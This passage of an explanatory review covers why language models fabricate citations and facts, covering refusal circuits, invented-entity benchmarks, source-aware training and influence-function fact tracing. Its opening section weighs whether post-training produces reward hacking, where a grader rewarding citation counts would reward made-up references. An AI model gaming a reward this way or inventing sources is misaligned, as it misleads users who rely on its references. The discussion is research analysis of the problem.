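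Naboulsi asks whether this is *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well on an imperfect measure while doing worse at what the measure is meant to capture. A grader that rewards citations without checking them would reward fabricated ones as much as real ones. To show that this could happen, Naboulsi trained a simple program to judge answers by surface features such as the number and format of citations. The final OLMo 2 release scored higher than the base model in 85.8% of pairs, but in only 51.6% of pairs where both answers had the same number of citations, so the program was mostly rewarding the number of citations.

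A simpler explanation is that post-training teaches models to do what a prompt asks. A model that has learned to supply sources on request but cannot look them up will fabricate some, even if training never rewarded fabrication.

I think the timing of the increase favours this explanation. Most of it appeared after training on example answers, before any training on preferences or rewards. The odds of a fabricated answer were 10 times those of the base models at that stage, and 17 times at both later stages. The explanation also fits the results of another of Naboulsi's prompts, which stated that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. With that prompt, the share of answers with citations fell to 31.9%, from 67.7% for the plain question.

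Rewards may still have contributed to the later increase. They could also have influenced the example answers if other post-trained models wrote some of them. Separating the explanations would require training copies of one model with different rewards, which Naboulsi didn't do.

The percentages are less certain than the direction of the changes. An AI judge with web search decided most of the doubtful citations, and Naboulsi alone labelled the sample used to check it. In that sample, the pipeline caught 78% of the fabricated citations, and 78% of the citations it flagged as fabricated were. Partway through the study, the judge also became more likely to call citations fabricated, although tests found no sign that this affected some stages of post-training more than others. All the models were open-weight, with 8 to 72 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial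 models.

### Questions about things that don't exist

If a subject is invented, the training text certainly has a gap there, and any information a model gives about it is fabricated. *PhantomBench* contains 62,411 such subjects, which Jung and Gonen made by recombining parts of real names. For example, "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". They discarded any invented name that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents.

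Six models were tested on the whole set and 17 others on parts of it. When asked directly whether an invented subject existed, the six models wrongly said yes 16.2% of the time. When asked what the name meant, which takes its existence for granted, they explained it 33.4% of the time. Newer models show the same pattern. For invented technical terms, Gemini 3.6 Flash fabricated 6.3% of the time on the direct question and 41.6% when asked for the meaning. Models can therefore often reject a name they would otherwise explain, although some of the difference may come from a general readiness to answer "no" when a question invites it.

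Gemma 3 12B placed one invented event, the "Delta Air train crash", in North Tarrytown, New York, and supplied a second name for it. Jung and Gonen also read 64 refusals and found that 17% contained false information about related subjects.

To see whether invented subjects are a good stand-in for rare ones, they also asked eight models about real subjects with at most 15 matches in the document collection, and about common ones with at least 500. Abstention rates on invented subjects correlated strongly with those on rare subjects (0.78) and weakly with those on common ones (0.31). The models also phrased their refusals similarly for invented and rare subjects, for instance by expressing uncertainty or suggesting that the name was a typo.

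This correlation supports using invented names to predict which models and questions will produce answers about rare subjects. But it compares how often models abstain, not how often they are wrong. An answer about a rare subject may be correct, so the fabrication rates may differ.

### How a familiar name can prevent a refusal

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), by Ferrando and colleagues, identifies some of the internal signals behind this behaviour. These signals are *features*, patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to some property of the text. In Google's Gemma 2 models, some features were active when a prompt named a film, song, city or athlete that the model could recall facts about, and others were active when it couldn't. Strengthening the "unknown" features made the chat model refuse questions about familiar subjects, while strengthening the "known" features made it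 fabricate facts about unfamiliar ones. The researchers had found these features in the base model, which suggests that post-training linked refusals to an existing signal of familiarity.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model therefore answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about the unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin". When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

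This arrangement can fail because a model may recognise a name without knowing the answer to a particular question about it. In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper on image recognition that other people had written. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the refusal. A half-familiar name can therefore be riskier than an unknown one, which may help explain why invented references so often have real authors.

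Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how the choice between answering and refusing develops as a model processes a question. They compared the model's scores for two possible first words: the most likely word to begin an answer and the most likely to begin a refusal. In one example from Qwen 3.5 4B, the answer word scored 3.25 higher, which makes it about 26 times as probable as the refusal word. In 97.6% of cases, the models went on to answer or refuse according to which word scored higher.

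In ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the difference was usually smaller for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, but it still favoured answering in 27% of the unanswerable cases. Parts of the model that favour answering tended to act in earlier layers than parts that favour refusing, which were often too weak to reverse the result. A small classifier using the activity of these parts chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did.

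Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control rather than knowledge, but they tested only questions that had no definite answer or came with a passage that lacked the necessary information. A question about an obscure person's birthday is different, because the model has to detect whether its own weights contain the answer.

Naboulsi's study is closer to that case. A classifier trained on the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter model separated the model's real citations from its fabricated ones with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier trained on ordinary true and false statements did no better than chance on the same citations, so the signal may be specific to citations. Neither result shows that the model uses the signal when it writes.

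### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Post-training can also encourage guessing when people write example answers containing facts that the model never learned. Such examples may teach the model to answer whether or not it has the information. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). According to Kalai and colleagues' summary of the result, fine-tuning on new information reduced hallucinations at first but later increased them.

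Newer work suggests that how new facts overlap with old ones matters more than how many new facts there are. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that after a model learned that an invented city, "Bergadena", is in Greece, it began to make errors about real cities such as Milan. Teaching it that "Loc_fcfb42" is in Greece had no such effect, even with many such facts. The label doesn't resemble a city's name, so the new fact apparently interfered less with what the model had learned about real cities.

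*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that when every example of one type of fact was new to the model, it hallucinated more than the overall share of new facts in the training data would suggest. The paper attributes the errors to weaker attention to the names in a question. Zucchet and colleagues had instead blamed damage to the stored details, but the two studies used different models and tasks, and both mechanisms could be real.

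The effect is partly avoidable. The 2026 paper proposes *self-distillation*, which limits how far the model's output probabilities move from their earlier values while it learns. When a model needs to learn a task but no new facts, freezing some of its weights also reduces the errors.

Specialised training doesn't reliably reduce fabrication either. On PhantomBench's invented medical terms, Google's MedGemma 4B fabricated 47% of the time, compared with 90% for the general model it is based on. But BioMistral 7B, another medical model, fabricated more often than its general counterpart (76% against 67%), as did the legal model SaulLM 7B on invented legal terms (90% against 64%).

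### Current error and abstention rates

On KGHaluBench, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B declined 55.9% of the questions, GPT-5 mini declined 49.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.4%. The KGHaluBench paper describes rates this high as a problem, because a model that declines half of all questions is much less useful.

More recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Its main score rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and gives zero for abstaining, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored just above zero, meaning they gave barely more correct answers than wrong ones.

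On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model, with 79% of answers correct. At most 21% of its answers were wrong, so its correct answers exceed its errors by at least 58 percentage points. The test has changed since 2025, so the comparison is inexact, but the improvement is large.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so it measures how often the model guesses when it should have abstained, not how many questions it can answer. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. Kalai and colleagues had pointed out that it may be easier for a small model to recognise its limits. A model that understands no Māori can decline a question in that language, while one that understands some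 has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

A model with a low hallucination rate can also be wrong most of the time when it does answer. Suppose a small model answered 5% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 8%. It would give wrong answers to 8% of the remaining 95%, or 7.6% of all questions, which is more than the 5% it answered correctly.

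## Asking a model where it learned a fact

If a model could name the training document behind an answer, users could check the document instead of trusting the answer. Chatbots supply sources when asked, but Naboulsi found that post-trained models fabricate many of them. A basic reason is that ordinary training keeps no usable record of which document the model learned each fact from.

### What the weights keep and what they lose

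Training starts from random weights and changes them slightly after each batch of text. After *T* changes, the result is

final weights = starting weights + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_*T*

Each Δ is one update, a list of small changes, one for each weight. In the simplest kind of training, the update is the step size times the direction that most quickly reduces the average loss on that batch.

The finished model contains only the total of its training updates. Just as 10 could be 7 + 3 or 4 + 6, the final value of a weight doesn't show which updates raised it and which lowered it. Documents in the same batch are combined into a single update. Each update also depends on what the weights were at the time, so the same document would have had a different effect earlier or later in training.

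Each of a model's billions of weights is the total of many training updates. Together, the weights can hold traces of particular documents, which is why models can reproduce passages that appeared many times in training. Researchers who still have the training text can try to estimate which documents influenced an answer, for instance with influence functions. A model answering a question has neither the documents nor the separate updates.

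Suppose, for simplicity, that training changes only one number, a model's score for "Melbourne" as the birthplace of the guitarist John Williams. An encyclopedia entry raises the score by 0.9, a concert programme by 0.6 and an interview by 0.5, and an article about the composer of the same name lowers it by 0.4. The final score is 1.6. If one long biography had replaced the first three documents and raised the score by 2.0, the final score would be the same. The two models would answer "Melbourne" equally often, and the score wouldn't show which documents had produced it.

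Suppose a user asks where the model learned this. The model predicts a likely answer, perhaps a well-known dictionary of music, because writers often cite such dictionaries for facts about musicians. The dictionary may well give Melbourne as his birthplace, which would make it a supporting document. But the model would have guessed the source, and the dictionary might not have been in the training text.

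A model can learn a source's name as it learns any other fact, but only if the training text puts the name near the claim. Scholarly papers often do this for the works they cite, but most web pages don't repeat their own title or address after each statement. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, argue that models fail to cite reliably because standard training neglects attribution.

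A common fact may have no single source to name. Thousands of documents state that Paris is the capital of France, and removing any one of them would hardly change the model. A singleton has exactly one source, but the fact appeared only once in training, and the source's name may not have appeared beside it.

References are often rare facts themselves. The link between a paper and a particular claim is even rarer, because people cite the same paper for many different reasons.

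A claim that a model composes itself usually has no supporting document. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave Adam Kalai's birthday as 3 July, but very likely no document stated that. When asked for the source of such a claim, a model can decline to give one, invent a document, or name a real one that says something else.

### References written from memory

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science and used software to check about 332,000 of them by title. Half matched no known work. The share of invented references ranged from 14.2% for a DeepSeek model to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. A manual check of 400 references that the software had marked as invented confirmed 392 of them.

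These rates don't show how often models invent references in everyday use. The prompt demanded exactly 10, 20 or 30 references and forbade an empty list, so a model that could recall too few papers had to invent the rest or disobey. The rates also leave out some errors, because a real title with the wrong authors counted as valid. Turning on an online search setting for half of the runs made no consistent difference. However, the researchers used a third-party service and warn that the setting may not have activated the developers' own search tools.

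The average share of invented references was lowest in computational linguistics (28.8%) and highest in digital libraries (80.2%). It also rose with the publication year given in the reference, from 27.6% for 2000 to 98.75% for 2025. Recent papers have had less time to collect citations, and most papers from 2025 appeared too late to be in these models' training text. This could explain the rise, but the rise could also occur if models tend to give invented papers recent dates.

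*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, a March 2026 audit of ten models, helps to separate these explanations because its prompts set the period. Some prompts asked for significant advances from 2020 to 2025, and others asked for the most important and influential papers on the same topics. The audit could not verify 74.1% of the references for recent work and 55.0% of those for influential work, and every model did worse on recent work. This suggests that models do have more trouble recalling recent papers, though influential papers are also better known for reasons other than age.

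The audit's overall rates are harder to interpret. They range from 11.4% to 56.8% across models, and the rate for all references together is 42%, which is lower than the rate for either kind of request. This is probably because the overall rates include prompts that supplied a list of real papers and asked the model to pick five.

The audit's numbers fit this explanation. Each model answered 606 prompts from memory (101 topics, two kinds of request and three repetitions) and apparently another 606 with lists. With eight references per answer from memory and five per answer from a list, a model would give 4,848 references from memory and 3,030 from lists. If about 65% of the references from memory and almost none of those from lists were wrong, the overall error rate would be about 40%.

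This would also change how to interpret the best result. GPT-5-mini had the lowest overall rate but gave only 3,555 references, not many more than the 3,030 it would have given by answering only the prompts with lists. Its low rate may therefore be weak evidence of its recall.

The audit's matching rule, however, raises the rates. It gives a reference 60 points for a matching title and 20 each for matching authors and year, and counts any total below 80 as hallucinated. Lowering the cutoff to 65 reduces the models' rates to between 9% and 24%. The lower cutoff seems fairer, because a model with web search judged that 71 of the 75 references scoring from 65 to 79 were real. The comparison between recent and influential papers is therefore more informative than any of the audit's absolute rates.

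The audit also concludes that models fabricate references only when a prompt asks for them, because none of the 3,030 answers in its control condition contained one. But the control prompts told the models not to cite anything, so this result doesn't show what a model does when the prompt doesn't mention references.

#### Asking more than once

Repeating a request gives some evidence of whether a reference is real. Xu and colleagues measured how often titles recurred when a model received the same request several times:

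stability = 1 − (number of different titles ÷ total number of references)

If a model gave ten references with only four different titles, the stability would be 0.6. For GPT-5, average stability was 0.51 for real references and 0.04 for invented ones, compared with 0.58 and 0.23 for the DeepSeek model. References that a model recalls tend to recur more than those it composes. The references that recurred most were to very well-known papers, such as the one that introduced the image-processing network U-Net.

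In the March audit, 88.9% of references that a model gave in at least two of three attempts were real, compared with 28.6% of those it gave only once. Titles that at least three models gave were real 95.6% of the time. If these figures include the prompts with lists, they overstate how well the method works, because models that copied from the same list would also repeat real references.

A recurring reference can still be wrong. Xu and colleagues found the same incorrect title for the AugMix paper in 16 published papers and traced it to a likely source, a "cite" button on the website OpenReview. A model trained on those papers could accurately recall a title that no paper has. A model may also cite a real reference that doesn't support its claim.

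Models did badly when Xu and colleagues asked them to check references. The 13 models judged 50 real and 50 faulty references and were right 38% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They accepted 30% of the real references and rejected 46% of the faulty ones. Both scores are below chance, which may reflect a problem with the test as well as poor judgement. For example, unusable answers may have been counted as wrong.

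### Which real papers models choose

Models can also favour a narrow set of papers without inventing any. The earlier analysis of GPT-4o's references couldn't show whether the model preferred the papers it cited or failed to recall others.

In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models papers to cite, so the models had little need to recall any from memory. The researchers collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a method for training one model to imitate another. In each prompt, they showed a model 30 of these papers, chosen at random, and asked it to write a short review or position piece citing at most ten. They kept the real titles and abstracts but invented new authors, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts.

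The twelve most-cited papers received 23 to 30% of the citations, depending on the model. If the models had chosen at random, the top twelve would have received 15.6%, which is more than a tenth because some papers would get more citations by luck. Each model left 2 to 20 papers uncited, although each paper appeared in about 30 prompts. Even models from different companies had similar preferences. When the researchers removed the limit of ten, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no clear preference.

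Fabrication can't explain these results, because at most 1.2% of any model's references were invented and the researchers removed those before the analysis. The difficulty of recalling a reference can't explain them either, since every paper was in the prompt. The models may still have recognised some of the titles and abstracts from training. Alemohammad and colleagues don't determine whether the shared preference reflects citation habits that the models absorbed or a common judgement about the papers' content.

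Eight experts who did part of the same task showed no comparable preference, but one of them completed 41 of the group's 53 prompts. The study also covers only one topic. Still, it gives a reason for caution when several models recommend the same paper. Their agreement is evidence that the paper exists, but the models may agree because they share a preference rather than because the paper is the best source.

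### Training models to name their sources

Ordinary text rarely names its source next to each fact, so one remedy is to add source names before training. Khalifa and colleagues tried this with 100,000 documents built from invented biographies. Each document mixed facts about two to four people and had an identifier made from the first letters of their surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". Each fact appeared in only one document, so it had only one correct source.

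They continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on these documents. They then used half the documents to fine-tune it to answer questions with an identifier, and tested it on the other half. The software allowed only identifiers that existed, so the model could cite the wrong document but couldn't invent one.

Putting the identifier once at the end of each document didn't work, because the model learned to produce it after the whole document and a question supplies only one fact. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly and named the right document first in 47.3% of those cases. Repeating the identifier added about 80% more tokens to the training text and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. With random eight-digit identifiers, the share of correct citations fell to 39.8%.

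An alternative was to put the identifier only at the end and train the model to write out the rest of the document before citing it. This also produced reasonable citations and harmed the model's other predictions less, but it made answers longer.

Khalifa and colleagues also improved citation by training the model on several copies of each document with the sentences in different orders. Copying the facts into other documents instead helped the model answer more questions but did not improve its citations, so learning a fact and learning its source need different kinds of repetition.

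#### Passive and active indexing

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) moved from invented biographies to real text in *CITE PRETRAIN*. They used Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers, along with invented documents that the models had not seen. Each document's title served as its identifier, and a language model wrote new titles where the originals were missing, poor or duplicated.

They compared two ways to teach the titles. In *passive indexing*, the title follows the text. In *active indexing*, a language model also writes questions and answers that connect the title to the facts in both directions. Some questions name a document and ask what it says about a subject. Others ask about a subject, and the answer combines facts from several documents and cites each document's title.

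After either kind of training, the researchers fine-tuned the models to answer questions with citations. The table gives *citation precision*, the percentage of citations that were correct, for two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model.

| Source of the questions | 7 billion parameters, no indexing | 7 billion, passive | 7 billion, active | 14 billion, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0 | 24.1 | 30.9 | 40.9 |
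| Web pages | 5.9 | 8.9 | 29.3 | 33.2 |
| Scientific papers | 0.6 | 2.4 | 32.6 | 34.8 |
| Invented documents | 0.9 | 2.4 | 24.4 | 30.8 |

The models did fairly well on Wikipedia without any indexing because its titles are easy to guess. The answer to a question about Richard III is probably in an article called "Richard III of England". A scientific paper's title is much harder to guess from a question about one of its findings, and passive indexing helped very little.

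A model can learn which title belongs to a text and still fail to cite that title as a source. In a separate test on the invented documents, Huang and colleagues gave a model the full text of a document and asked for its title. With passive indexing, the model was right 27.0% of the time, and repeating the training text more often raised this to 74.6%. But when the model had only a question and its own answer to work from, the extra repetition lowered its score from 7.8% to 6.0%. Active indexing scored 95.2% with the full text and 54.2% with only the question and answer.

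Active indexing also taught the model more than how to guess plausible titles. Huang and colleagues sorted the questions by how closely the correct title resembled the question and answer, compared with other titles. Precision was 55.9% when the correct title stood out and 40.0% when hundreds of other titles were typically a closer match.

Some of the remaining errors looked like guesses based on titles. One model, asked how Boston was addressing unequal access to communications technology, cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure", which did not contain the answer. In another case, a model gave good reasons why online communities fall apart as they grow, but repeatedly cited a document about the far right in Canada.

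Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1, which did not have this training. It scored 93.0 out of 100 for the accuracy of its answers about scientific papers, but none of its citations were correct. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the software restricted the other models to titles in the collection and couldn't do this for GPT-4.1. Its citations for the web pages also scored zero, but it couldn't have known those titles because a language model had written them for the study.

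#### Limits of scale

Even with active indexing, most citations in the main tests were wrong. The scores for scientific papers and invented documents may be slightly too low, because the researchers accepted only one document per question when others might also have supported the answer. Restricting citations to known titles helps the models, because it prevents them from inventing references.

The collection had about 392 million tokens, while developers train large commercial models on trillions. Active indexing added about seven tokens of questions and answers for each token of original text, so applying it to a whole training set would be very expensive. Precision rose with model size between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and was still rising when the added text reached 16 times the size of the original. These experiments don't show whether it would keep rising in much larger models, or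 how well models could tell apart billions of documents instead of the tens of thousands tested.

A correct citation also doesn't always show where the model learned the fact. Many of the Wikipedia facts were probably already in Qwen2.5's earlier training data, so the article the model cites may support an answer it learned elsewhere. The invented documents are a better test because their facts were new to the model. Both model sizes in the table had their lowest precision on these documents.

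Searching for documents when the user asks a question usually works better than relying on the indexed model. When search results for the invented documents were good, the system with search was right and the indexed model wrong on 38.6% of questions, while the reverse happened on 8.3%. When search results were poor, the indexed model did better, so Huang and colleagues recommend combining the two methods.

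### Telling a supplied document from memory

When a prompt contains a document, a user might ask the simpler question of whether the answer came from that document or from the model's own knowledge. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) studies what determines the reply in four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

Each prompt contained a one-sentence document and a question. If the document said that the capital of France is Tokyo, the model answered "Tokyo" and then reported the document as its source. If the document was about snow, the model answered "Paris" and reported its own knowledge as the source.

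A model could produce this report by looking at the document again, because it stores intermediate results for every token it has processed and uses them when it writes later tokens. To test this, the researchers waited until the model had answered "Tokyo", then deleted the stored results for the document or replaced them with those for an irrelevant one, and only then asked about the source. The report never changed in any of the four models.

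They next took two conversations in which the model had answered "Paris", once after reading that Paris is the capital and once after reading about snow. They copied the stored results for the question and answer from the first conversation into the second. The model then reported the document as its source, although the document was about snow. The report matched the copied results in every case. The words of the question and answer were identical in both conversations, so the report must have depended on something the model had stored while answering.

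This doesn't show that such reports are accurate. The researchers included only conversations in which the model's first report matched what they expected, and they tested one wording of the question about the source. They also can't tell whether the stored results record that the model used the document or only that a relevant document was available. When the document contains the answer "Paris" and the model also learned it in training, both sources could have contributed.

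A separate classifier can also detect whether a model is reading a fact from a passage or remembering it from training. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) created cases in which only the passage or only the model's memory should have supplied a name. If the model could already recall the name, they removed it from the passage, and if it couldn't, they left the name in. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, simple classifiers that used the model's internal activity identified the source with scores of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers given only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.68, so clues in the wording explain only part of this result.

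Models don't reliably use this information when they write citations. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), researchers changed a fact in every supplied passage that stated it. A model that still gave the original version must have answered from memory, and no supplied passage supported its answer. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters attached a citation to 187 of 199 such answers. When they took an answer from the passages, they cited a correct passage 86 to 99.5% of the time. Two of the four were versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, in which Brink and colleagues' classifiers could detect whether an answer came from a passage or from memory.

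Naming the training document behind an answer is much harder than telling whether the answer came from the prompt or from the model's own knowledge. A guess between those two sources will be right half the time, but a guess among billions of training documents will almost never be right. A document in the prompt affects the model's calculations while it answers, and the stored results can preserve that effect until someone asks about the source. A training document affected the weights long before the conversation began, and its effect has since merged with those of all the others. Correctly reporting that an answer came from the model's own knowledge does not narrow down which training documents were responsible.

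## Tracing a claim to training documents from outside the model

A researcher who has a model's training text can trace a claim to documents in it without querying the model. A *supporting document* states the claim. An *influential document* would change the model's output if it were removed from the training text, whether or not it states the claim. Supporting and influential documents are often different.

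In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) traced a model's correct answer that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The training passage their method ranked most influential was a biography of another man, Alemayehu G. Mariam, a political scientist in California. The model had probably guessed the Ethiopian capital from Shumye's Ethiopian first name. When the model correctly placed the Munich Symphony Orchestra in Germany, the top-ranked passage was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra.

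A document can also state a fact but have almost no influence, like any one of the thousands that call Paris the capital of France.

### Influence functions

The direct way to measure a document's influence is to delete it, train the model again and see how the output changes. This *leave-one-out* test needs a new training run for every document, which nobody can afford for a large model. An *influence function* estimates the result from the finished model alone:

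influence of *z* on *z*′ = ∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *z* is a training document, *z*′ is the claim and *L* is the loss. The gradient ∇*L*(*z*) lists how quickly the loss on the document changes as each weight increases. The Hessian, *H*, describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the final weights. Multiplying the document's gradient by the inverse Hessian, *H*⁻¹, estimates how the weights would change if the document were removed from training. The claim's gradient, ∇*L*(*z*′), converts that change into a change in the loss on the claim.

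Dividing the result by the number of training documents gives the predicted increase in the loss if the document were missing. A positive number means the document made the claim more probable, and a negative number means it made the claim less probable.

Suppose a model has a single weight, its score for "Melbourne" as the birthplace of the guitarist John Williams, and is trained on three documents. The best-fitting score is 3 for an encyclopedia entry that gives his birthplace, 4 for an article about Melbourne's guitarists that never mentions him, and −1 for an article about the composer John Williams. The loss on each document is half the squared difference between the model's score and the best-fitting score. Training minimises the average loss, so the final score is the average of the three best-fitting scores, which is 2.

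The best-fitting score for the claim is 3, the same as for the encyclopedia entry. Each gradient is the model's score minus the best-fitting score, so the claim's gradient is −1. The Hessian is 1. The article about Melbourne's guitarists has a gradient of −2, so its estimate is (−1) × 1 × (−2) ÷ 3, or about 0.67.

| Document removed | States the claim? | Gradient | Estimated change in loss on the claim | True change after retraining |
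|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entry on the guitarist | Yes | −1 | +0.33 | +0.63 |
| Article about Melbourne's guitarists | No | −2 | +0.67 | +1.50 |
| Article about the composer | No | 3 | −1.00 | −0.38 |

The estimates have the right signs and are in the right order, but their sizes are wrong because the formula assumes a tiny change to the training text, and removing one document out of three is a large change. With 1,000 copies of each document, the estimates for removing a single copy would be within 0.1% of the true changes. In this example, the article about Melbourne's guitarists has more influence on the claim than the only document that states it.

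#### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. Developers usually stop training earlier, and a neural network's loss can be flat or curve downwards in some directions. The curvature in a flat direction is zero, so the formula would divide by zero. Researchers avoid these problems by adjusting the Hessian, but Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the usual adjustments move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect.

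The leave-one-out effect is also an imperfect target. Two training runs on the same text can produce somewhat different models by chance, and this variation can hide the effect of one document. Removing one document at a time also misses the combined effect of several. If ten documents state a fact, removing one may change nothing, although removing all ten might stop the model from learning it.

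#### Approximations for large models

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, which is about 6 × 10¹⁹ for a model with 8 billion weights. That is too many to store, so researchers approximate the Hessian. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three methods. In all three, they compressed each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, using a random projection that roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are. They also scaled the gradients to the same length, so that a document couldn't rank highly just because its gradient was large.

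*Gradient similarity* ranks documents by how closely their gradients match the claim's, ignoring curvature. Chang and colleagues' *TrackStar* estimates curvature from the way gradients vary across training documents and test questions. It gives less weight to patterns that many of the questions share, such as the phrase "died in the city of". *K-FAC* approximates the Hessian one layer at a time, using two smaller matrices for each layer, one for the layer's inputs and one for the error signals that reach it in training. In theory, K-FAC is the most faithful of the three.

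These methods are still expensive. Chang and colleagues' compressed gradients for one training set took up 87 terabytes.

### Tests of fact tracing

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) defined *fact tracing* as finding the training examples that taught a model a particular fact. They fine-tuned Google's mT5 model on sentences from Wikipedia and chose facts that it got wrong beforehand and right afterwards. The model had probably learned these facts from the new sentences, so they knew which sentences a good tracing method should find.

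Each method's score is its *mean reciprocal rank*. For each question, a method gets 1 if the highest-ranked supporting sentence comes first in its ranking, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on, and these values are averaged. BM25, a standard keyword search that gives more weight to rare words, scored 0.78 without using the model. The best gradient method scored 0.62, and combining it with a comparison of the model's internal representations raised this to 0.68. The model-based methods scored lower even though they had to rank only the supporting sentences and a few hundred others.

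Keyword search has an advantage when the question and the document use the same words. Akyürek and colleagues therefore ran a second test with invented facts, in which the same entity could appear as "entity-4" or "IV-entity". The gradient method scored a perfect 1.00, and BM25, a keyword search method, scored 0.88.

The invented facts also avoided a problem called *saturation*. Once a model has learned a fact, its loss and gradient on that fact are close to zero, so a gradient method has little to detect. mT5 had already been trained on Wikipedia, so it may have partly learned many of the real facts before the test began.

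#### Searching a whole training set

Chang and colleagues applied TrackStar to a model with 8 billion parameters and to all 365 million passages of its training text. Searching a whole corpus is much harder than ranking a few hundred candidates. In their tests, the gradient method from *TRAK* (2023) scored 0.401 with about 300 distractors per question, but only 0.001 among 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences.

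The researchers tested 5,415 facts and used another language model to judge whether a passage supported each one. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The last column below gives the average change over the top ten passages. Gecko is a search method that compares texts by meaning.

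| Method | Mean reciprocal rank of supporting passages | Supporting passage in the top ten | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar found passages that changed the model more. BM25's occasional poor picks don't fully explain this difference. In the test on Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences already labelled as stating the fact changed the probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for TrackStar's choices.

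I think this measure favours TrackStar, because the effect of one more training step is close to what a gradient method calculates. That effect also differs from the leave-one-out effect. The model may have learned a fact from a supporting passage early in training, so one more step on that passage at the end would add little. The results show that support and influence can differ, but they probably exaggerate the difference.

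As models grew and trained for longer, TrackStar's top passages more often stated the fact. When a fact's two names appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, nearly 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages supported the fact. For rarer facts, more of the top passages matched only part of a name, as in the Alemayehu example. This fits the evidence that models fill gaps by guessing from similar cases.

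Some results were just noise. For the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics and gaming.

#### Two models from Cohere

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a refined version of K-FAC to rank 5 million training documents by their influence on two models' answers to 40 factual questions. The models, from the company Cohere, had 7 and 35 billion parameters. For 55% of the questions, the 500 documents that most influenced the smaller model's response included at least one containing the answer. For the larger model, the figure was 30%.

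The other answers may still have had supporting documents in the training text. The ranking covered only a sample of 5 million documents, so it missed many supporting ones. The larger model was also asked more obscure questions, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened. The researchers chose the questions so that each model got half of them wrong, and a document with the right answer is less likely to have led to a wrong one.

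Ruis and colleagues also checked whether influence scores predict what happens when documents are missing. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, then repeated the training without the 2,000 examples with the highest influence scores. Accuracy averaged 38%, compared with 57% when they removed 2,000 examples at random. Influence scores therefore identify examples that affect accuracy, at least in fine-tuning and for large groups of examples.

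#### Retraining without the relevant text

Sindlinger and colleagues applied this kind of check to a model's main training. When they retrained their Wikipedia model without the relevant sentences, it lost 261 facts. Those facts made a good test of influence functions because the removed sentences had evidently mattered, so an influence function ought to find them. They did the same with a model trained on part of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and that model lost 52 facts.

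For each fact, they scored the removed sentences together with a fixed sample of 5 million others. They ranked the sentences by how much more each one influenced a true statement, such as "Paris is in France", than a false one, such as "Paris is in Germany". They then counted how many of the top ten mentioned both parts of the fact.

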